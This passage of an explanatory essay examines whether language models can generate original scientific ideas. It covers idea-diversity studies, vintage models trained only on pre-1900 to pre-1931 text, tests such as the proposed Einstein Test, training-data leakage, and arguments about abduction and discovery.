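The narrowing is even harder to interpret. Many AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists will mostly use them on topics where data are plentiful. Papers that used AI would then cover a narrower range of topics even if nobody had abandoned the others. Most of the tools were older methods for analysing data, such as support vector machines, which sort examples into categories and don't propose research questions. The study is therefore a reason to monitor how varied research is across a whole field, but it provides little evidence about whether language models can have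 original ideas.

Bao and colleagues also found that, across 39 million papers from medicine and the social sciences, the share whose abstracts reported a null result had been rising but fell after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The timing fits their finding about null hypotheses, though other changes in publishing could also have contributed.

### Looking where researchers don't

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to make a system propose ideas that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of themselves. Their method has four steps:

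1. A language model summarises the methods in 16,068 papers about language models, and software groups the recurring ideas into 273 "atoms", such as a particular training technique.
2. A small model learns to predict which atoms appear together in a paper. Its average log probability for a combination is the combination's coherence.
3. Another model learns from the publications of 39,791 authors which combinations suit the interests of an existing group of researchers. A combination that suits no group gets a high score for unavailability.
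4. A program ranks all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three atoms, and Claude Opus 4.7 turns the best 300 into short proposals.

The ranking uses

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

with both quantities put on a common scale. At β = 0, the program picks the combinations most like existing papers. At β = 1, it picks the ones researchers are least likely to think of, whether or not they make sense. The researchers used β = 0.7.

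For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the list of atoms and asked for 300 promising combinations, either one per request or all in one reply. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a collection effectively contains. If 300 ideas fell into 50 equal groups of identical ideas, with nothing in common between groups, the score would be 50.

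| How the 300 ideas were chosen | Effective number of different ideas | Ideas sharing at least two atoms with another |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 250.4 | 8.0% |
| Alien Space method | 225.2 | 51.3% |
| Claude, one reply | 197.9 | 81.7% |
| Gemini, one reply | 182.7 | 94.0% |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97.4 | 94.0% |
| Claude, separate requests | 56.5 | 96.3% |

Random choice gives the most variety, so the Alien Space method is useful only if its ideas are also good. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each scored one idea from each of four sources. The Alien Space method and Claude's separate requests tied at 4.03, ahead of random choice at 3.75 and Gemini at 3.68. With ten ideas per source, these differences mean very little. Random combinations did surprisingly well, perhaps because Claude wrote up all the proposals and can make almost any combination sound reasonable.

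The researchers also put ten ideas from each source through an automated research system that ran small experiments and wrote reports. GPT-5.5 judged the reports and tended to prefer those based on Alien Space ideas. It agreed with individual experts on 68 per cent of a separate set of judgements, so its judgements are useful but can't replace a follow-up like the one in 2025. During this process, Claude's ideas drifted towards interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which was the subject of two of its ten initial ideas and eight of its ten final reports.

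A more objective test used only papers from before 2025 to predict which combinations would appear in papers from 2025. Of more than 1.1 million possible combinations, 2,424 appeared. When the program ranked combinations by coherence alone, its top 10,000 included 762 of these, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 had never appeared in an earlier paper in the collection. With β at 0.4, the total fell to 453, but the number of new combinations rose to 40, about three times the number expected by chance.

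A model trained only to predict existing papers can therefore help find combinations that don't appear in them. Moving further from what researchers know eventually stopped helping, and at β = 0.9 the top 10,000 suggestions included none of the 2025 combinations. Those suggestions may have been worthless, or they may have been good ideas that nobody had thought of within a year. This test can't distinguish between the two.

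The method is combinational in Boden's terms, and Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that it can't produce a new atom. Two of them co-founded Tiptree, which funded the work and sells research-discovery tools.

### Where the sameness comes from

Prompting has a large effect on the variety of a model's ideas. In the Alien Space experiment, the effective number of different ideas from Claude rose from 56.5 with separate requests to 197.9 when the same model wrote them all in one reply. With separate requests, Claude kept producing the same few ideas because it had no access to those it had already proposed, as it did within a single reply.

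But a better prompt may not be enough. The 2024 agent was given the titles of its earlier ideas and still repeated itself, though it used an older model and produced 4,000 ideas per topic instead of 300. People asked for 4,000 ideas on one narrow topic would presumably repeat themselves too, but nobody has measured how much.

Prediction alone shouldn't make a model less varied than the people it learned from. Like the perfect imitator of chess players, a perfect predictor of research proposals would be as varied as its sources at a temperature of 1 and less varied at lower temperatures. But it would also reproduce gaps in the record, which may be why models propose so few null hypotheses.

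Training after the prediction stage could also reduce variety, as reinforcement learning did in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But in Bao and colleagues' study, reasoning models, which developers typically train with a lot of reinforcement learning, proposed more varied hypotheses than the other models. All the models in that study had been further trained to some extent to follow instructions. To separate the effect of later training from that of prediction, researchers would have to give the same prompts to a base model and its further-trained version, and none of these studies did.

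## Models cut off before Einstein

Reviewers who rate a new research idea have to guess whether it is right, but we already know which old ideas were right. A developer could therefore train a model only on text from before a famous discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. A clear success would refute the claim that AI systems cannot produce original ideas, even when those ideas are new frameworks.

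In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a test of this kind, in which a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 would try to come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Wolf had suggested using discoveries too recent for a model to have read about, but it can take decades to find out which of those matter.

Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, instead strip the technical terms from landmark discoveries and present them as puzzles. That makes the answers harder to recognise, but they are still in the training data. The remaining option is a vintage model, which is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date.

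### The Einstein Test

A more detailed proposal from 2026, called the Einstein Test, adds several safeguards:

1. Developers submit the design of their system and its training procedure before anyone chooses a discovery.
2. A committee of experts picks the discovery and collects the knowledge that existed before it. Testers make sure that the system gets no other knowledge in training.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without drawing attention to facts that only later turned out to be crucial.
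4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that scientists of the period could have done, they provide it.

The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The proposal leaves open how much time the system gets and how many discoveries it must reproduce.

The fourth rule matters because reasoning can't replace a missing measurement. A model with a cutoff of 1875 would have no training data on radioactivity or the electron, which physicists discovered in the 1890s, so expecting it to invent nuclear power would be unfair. General relativity is a fairer target because Einstein needed very little new data.

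Formal equivalence may be too easy a standard, however. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found nothing. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it get shorter, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 did without the ether. It gives the time t′ for an observer moving at speed v as

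t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light, and t and x are the time and position for an observer at rest. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a moving clock advances by 0.8 seconds for every second at rest. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, notes that predecessors such as Henri Poincaré had regarded t′ as "fictitious time". Einstein's radical step was to treat it as real time. A system with a cutoff just before 1905 might find the formula in an older paper and pass on formal equivalence, although it had missed the idea that made the theory a new framework.

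Hassabis's 1911 cutoff has a similar problem, because text from before then could include Einstein's equivalence principle, which holds that inside a small closed box, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. The principle grew out of what Einstein later called the happiest thought of his life, that someone falling freely from a roof feels no gravity. He had that thought in 1907 and published the principle in a review article the same year.

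After 1911, the remaining work was mostly a search for the right equations. Einstein turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann for the mathematics of curvature, and by 1913 they nearly had the answer. They rejected it because they wrongly believed it didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, and Einstein needed two more years to find the mistake. A model that completed this work would have done something extraordinary, but it would have started from Einstein's central idea. To test whether a model can come up with that idea, the cutoff has to be before 1907.

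### A model trained on text from before 1900

Michael Hla's experiment meets that condition. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then trained it further in physics. He gave it experimental findings that the physics of the time could not explain and had a modern language model grade its answers.

Some of the model's output was partly right. It included the statement that light comes in definite amounts of energy, which is close to the idea behind Einstein's 1905 explanation of how light knocks electrons out of metals. It also included the suggestion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla himself thinks the most likely explanation is plausible parroting, meaning the model produced physics-like sentences and some happened to resemble the right answer.

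He is probably right. His prompts already stated the contradiction that the new theory had to resolve, and finding that contradiction was a large part of the original work. Readers before 1900 also knew Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so a model's sentence about definite amounts of energy could come indirectly from Newton.

Follow-up questions about an idea's consequences would help to show whether a model had grasped the idea or had only repeated or happened on the right words. In Einstein's account, the energy of each packet of light is proportional to the light's frequency, so doubling the frequency should double the energy. The equivalence principle implies that clocks run faster higher up, by a fraction gh/c² for a height h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. A clock 100 metres above another should gain about one second in three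 million years.

### talkie

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger vintage model. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text, about twelve times as much as Hla used. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date were in the public domain in the United States.

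They first measured how surprising the model found later history, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from *The New York Times*. The measure is

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

In the earlier kettle example, the loss of 4.02 over the 17 characters of " began to whistle" comes to 0.34 bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of this rise may come from unfamiliar names and words rather than unexpected events. A better test of foresight would compare real later events with invented ones written in the same style.

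Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, which dates from decades after 1930, so the models could have learned nothing about it in training. The researchers put a few example functions in the prompt, gave the models 100 tries at each problem, and counted the problems they solved at least once. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly as they got larger.

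All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "mjqqt". The model had to write the decoding function, and it copied the encoding line and changed one plus sign to a minus.

This is a tiny achievement, but for once we can be nearly certain that the answer was new to the system. The model must have learned something from old books about reversing an operation and applied it to a notation it had never seen. A program that only copied would have left the plus sign alone. Still, one success among many tries could be partly luck, and Levine and colleagues say the ability has a long way to go before it is notable.

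talkie's forecasts show how strongly a vintage model leans on the opinions of its time. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its picture of 2026 featured steamships crossing from London to New York in ten days. When asked about a second world war, it replied that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also warned of tension between China and Japan.

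Talkie gave this answer even though its training data contained traces of the war. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The version with 13 billion also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the text for anachronisms, but some later documents got through. A model can therefore predict that an event won't happen even though its training data describes it, so testers can't rule out a leak just by asking about the event.

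Levine and colleagues planned a successor about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of its kind. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT.

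### Looking for leaks

Old books often contain text added later, such as library stamps, catalogue entries or modern introductions. TimeCapsuleLLM, a hobby project trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder than most to keep such material out. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from 54 billion tokens of text, then trained the model on that text for about two and a half passes.

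They also took care with the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot, because developers usually use examples written by people or modern models. In their examples, each answer could use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the". The other projects did less to keep modern knowledge out at this stage. talkie learned partly from conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after training. Luo and colleagues note that Hla's model, which they call GPT-1900, learned from answers that modern models had written freely.

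To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured the models' surprise, as Levine and colleagues had done, and then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the answers. The strict standard required the right year and correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed standard did not require the year.

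The table combines these results with scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). The science scores are for the base models, and the event scores are for versions trained to chat.

| Model | Cutoff | School science questions right | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
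| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 23.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 35.6% | 34.5% | 0.9% |

A leak rate of 0.6 per cent means that TypewriterLM had correct information about roughly seven of 1,168 later events. But the model also failed to recall most of the events from before its cutoff, which its training text should have covered far more fully, so it would show few leaks even if that text contained many. This may also be why talkie, which has the best recall of the three models, shows the most leakage.

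Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. In both cases, the library had dated a long-running series by its first volume. The series began before 1913, so the filter let through volumes that came out decades later.

The surprise curve is an even weaker check, because it can rise without a clean cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese text up to 1840. Its surprise rose for histories of later years, as expected. But other models of old Chinese text showed a similar rise whether or not their training text ended in 1840. One had trained on a collection that contained the test work, yet it scored 1.09 on a measure where 1 means no change. General-purpose modern models scored between 0.99 and 1.01.

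### Why a failure would prove little

Most of these school science questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25 per cent. Hla's model did no better, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, got 51.6 per cent. The modern wording may have held Hla's model back, since it did somewhat better on a separate test of common sense after Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions in older prose. Still, we wouldn't expect a person who had to guess at school science to discover relativity, so a failure by this model is almost no evidence about what prediction can achieve.

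The quality of the text is part of the problem. Someone has to scan every page from before the computer age, and standard software makes many mistakes converting the images to text. Levine and colleagues found that for the same amount of computing, a model trained on such transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Modern software based on language models reads the pages better, but it sometimes inserts modern facts that the model is not supposed to see, so Levine and colleagues are building their own transcription system.

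The models were also trained on the wrong material. talkie's text is mainly English, and nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's comes from one collection of Harvard's library books, while Royal Society papers make up 0.13 per cent. Einstein published in German and read much of his physics in German, so a training set of mostly English novels, sermons and newspapers leaves out much of the physics he read.

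Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin" of the same design, trained on web text with the same amount of computing. On average, talkie did worse. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language and arithmetic. So training on old text doesn't make a model useless, but even the modern twin is far weaker than the systems that solved the mathematics problems of 2026. Those systems also had far more reinforcement learning than any of these vintage models.

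Finally, nearly every physicist alive in 1911 could read the papers Einstein read, and almost none of them came close to general relativity, so a model that failed would be doing no worse than most physicists. The test can tell us about the novelty claim only if models sometimes pass it, or if they keep failing on much easier discoveries from the same period.

### How a success could mislead

If a vintage model did produce relativity, the first suspicion would be that later text had leaked into its training data. If just 0.001 per cent of TypewriterLM's text came from after the cutoff, that would be 540,000 tokens, enough for several popular books on relativity. Tests based on historical events might miss them, because a book about physics need not mention a war or a treaty.

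The answer could also be in the old texts. In the 1870s the mathematician William Clifford speculated that the motion of matter might really be a change in the curvature of space, so a model that proposed something similar might be repeating him. Clifford had no equations for gravity, so anyone tracing the source of the model's theory would have to check how much of it the model had worked out, as well as whether the basic idea was new.

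Prompts can also give the model hindsight. A tester who lists three puzzling experiments in the prompt has already discarded hundreds of other findings that seemed just as important at the time. Gowers's measure of hints applies here too, because a shorter list means the tester has done more of the work. The Einstein Test warns against this but relies on experts to prevent it, and those experts all know the answer.

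A judge who knows the answer has the opposite problem and reads too much into vague sentences. "Gravity and acceleration are alike" sounds profound to a reader who has studied Einstein. One remedy would be to mix the model's answers with answers from a model trained on the same text but given irrelevant prompts, and see whether the judge can tell them apart.

The problem gets worse if developers use the judge's scores as a reward in training. Turing's limit on how much a pupil can learn from rewards offers little protection. A score on a five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits, so 10,000 graded answers could carry up to 23,000 bits. A hundred-character statement of the equivalence principle takes perhaps 100 bits. Most of the information in real scores would be about style and clarity, but a judge that gives slightly higher scores to answers resembling modern physics could still steer a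 model towards them, even if the training text contained no modern sentences.

### The argument that language models can't jump

Some critics think that better vintage models would fail too, because inventing a theory is different in kind from predicting text. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his version of this argument on three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. A doctor who knows that measles causes a rash can deduce that a patient with measles will get one. If she sees many patients with both, she can infer the rule by induction. If she sees a rash and guesses that the cause is measles, she is using abduction, which means proposing an explanation for what she observed.

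Zahavy accepts that AI systems are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He thinks a current model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years, but he denies that it could have come up with the assumptions.

His main reason is that models learn from errors, and Newton's theory had hardly any. In Newtonian physics, an object's weight is its gravitational mass times g, and its acceleration a is this force divided by its inertial mass, or resistance to being moved:

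a = (m_gravitational / m_inertial) × g

Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to within about one part in a billion. The planets also moved as predicted, except for a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Zahavy thinks it would also have explained Mercury's orbit by adding Vulcan, because the geometry Einstein needed makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

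According to Zahavy, Einstein got past this by imagining physical sensations, such as being in an accelerating lift. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he thinks language models can do ordinary abduction, which selects from known explanations as the doctor does. He thinks they lack "manipulative abduction", which invents an explanation for which no words exist yet. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens, and cites Genie, which his own employer developed, as a promising step.

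The history supports part of this. Observations alone did not force anyone to adopt general relativity, and the measurements that confirmed it came later. But coincidences and contradictions can also suggest that a theory needs replacing, even without a prediction error. Newton's theory doesn't explain why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Physics textbooks recorded this coincidence, and Einstein started by taking it seriously. Zahavy himself says that an AI system could plausibly find the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light by searching the literature for contradictions. Developers could reward a system for explaining coincidences and resolving contradictions, though they would need a way to score that.

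Going through a more complicated stage isn't a special obstacle either. Search programs can take a temporary loss when they predict an eventual gain, as AlphaGo did with a stone that became useful about a hundred moves later. A physics program would lack an equivalent of AlphaGo's estimate of who is winning, which is a serious gap in its ability to judge theories rather than to invent them.

Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump rests on one case study and no experiments of his own. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but that is only how one person found the theory, and there may be other ways to find it. Zahavy also cites a model that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity, but later work traced most of that failure to the researchers' setup.

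Events since the paper came out in January 2026 have also weakened the argument. Zahavy describes the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of abduction that leaves out the part where the solver acts on the world. Two months later, ARC-AGI-3 added that part, and by September a language model had scored almost perfectly on it. The games have far fewer possible rules than nature does, and they provide the world, which Einstein had to imagine. But language models can now form a hypothesis by acting and watching what happens.

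The gluon formula, a result in physics, also supports Zahavy's view. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicist Andrew Strominger carefully chose a problem that earlier efforts had failed to solve but that people understood well enough to state clearly. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI, called the result "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". It was a deduction within an existing theory, the kind of result Zahavy expected.

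A more ambitious preprint from November 2026 proposes a new approach to quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to combine general relativity with quantum physics. IO+ reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed it using about 400 million tokens of work by GPT-6 Astra. He claims that the approach gives finite answers where calculations normally produce infinities, and that it reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that he attributes to the AI, and Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory holds up, it won't show that a model can develop one alone, because a person led the project.

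### Believing against the data

The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that people can hold a belief that the available data contradict and then look for evidence to support it, while a language model learns from how often people have said things. In their example, a model trained on everything written up to Galileo's time would have favoured the Earth-centred view found in the great majority of those texts over his view that the Earth moves around the sun.

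In Adam Mastroianni's version, quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*, an AI in ancient Greece would say you can't land on the moon because the moon is a god. Conviction may even help people make discoveries. In his newsletter The Ruffian, Ian Leslie builds on Zahavy's remarks about Kepler, whose mystical respect for the sun led him to put it at the centre. Leslie adds the example of Michael Faraday, whose Christian belief in an orderly creation encouraged him to look for unity between separate forces.

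This argument is right about a model's default answer, which will repeat a mistake that nearly everyone makes, as the chess arithmetic showed. But a model trained on Copernicus also learns to predict what a Copernican would write next, and it can follow that line of argument if someone asks it to, or if it tries several lines in turn.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is an example of a model going against received opinion. In mathematics, though, a proof settles the matter however many people disagree. Galileo had no proof, but through his telescope he saw Venus go through phases that Ptolemy's Earth-centred system could not produce. He contradicted the books partly because he had data that they lacked. A model without a telescope would not have had that data, even if it was able to contradict received opinion.

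Stubborn belief also has a poor record overall. Kepler's mysticism led him to try to fit the planets' orbits around the five regular solids, which didn't work. Trust in Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune, but it later led them to search for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. We remember Galileo because later evidence supported him. Developers could easily make a model more stubborn, but they would still need a way to tell its good convictions from its bad ones.

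### Discoveries that the earlier literature made predictable

Most discoveries don't overturn the textbooks. In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict more ordinary discoveries, such as the finding that one gene affects another. Their system, developed mainly at Sony AI, turns biomedical papers into a network of about 255,000 concepts joined by 7.1 million dated statements. Each statement gives one of 23 types of relation between two concepts, for example that a drug prevents a disease. Hakken uses the network's growth over time and sentences about each concept to estimate which relations are missing.

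Besold and colleagues gave the model only the statements published up to 1990, 2000 or 2010 and checked which later discoveries it predicted. On average across the types of relation, the share it predicted fell by only about 8 per cent over the decade after the cutoff. The pattern was nearly the same for all three cutoffs. They conclude that the structure of the literature makes many discoveries "predictable in advance".

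The share of later discoveries that Hakken predicted overstates how much it had learned. The historical tests did not count wrong predictions, because a relation that nobody has reported may still be true. A system that predicted everything would therefore get a perfect score. As a control, Besold and colleagues shuffled Hakken's scores at random within each type of relation, and the shuffled scores still found about 24 per cent of the discoveries in the early years. Hakken did substantially better than this, so it had learned something.

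Leakage is possible here too, because Hakken includes a language model released in 2024 that may have been trained on text about the discoveries Hakken was supposed to predict. Besold and colleagues think this is very unlikely to matter but can't rule it out. An earlier version without a language model did about as well overall in a test with a 2020 cutoff, which is good evidence that most of the predictive power came from the network.

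They also tried to make new discoveries. Hakken produced about 1.5 million hypotheses related to ageing, and experts picked three for an outside laboratory to test. The experiments supported two of them. One was that TP53, the gene most often mutated in human cancers, affects the activity of a gene called BAMBI. The other linked the enzyme RAF1 to TNF, a gene involved in inflammation. These relations appear not to have been known before. But genes influence one another in so many ways that two successes out of three are hard to interpret unless some randomly chosen pairs are also tested.

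Hakken can only connect concepts that are already in its network. This restriction matters less for general relativity, which connects gravity and curvature, both familiar concepts in 1911. But Hakken's network cannot represent quantities or conditions, so it could at most have proposed that the two are related, which Clifford had already suggested. It could not have written down the equation for how much curvature a given amount of matter produces.
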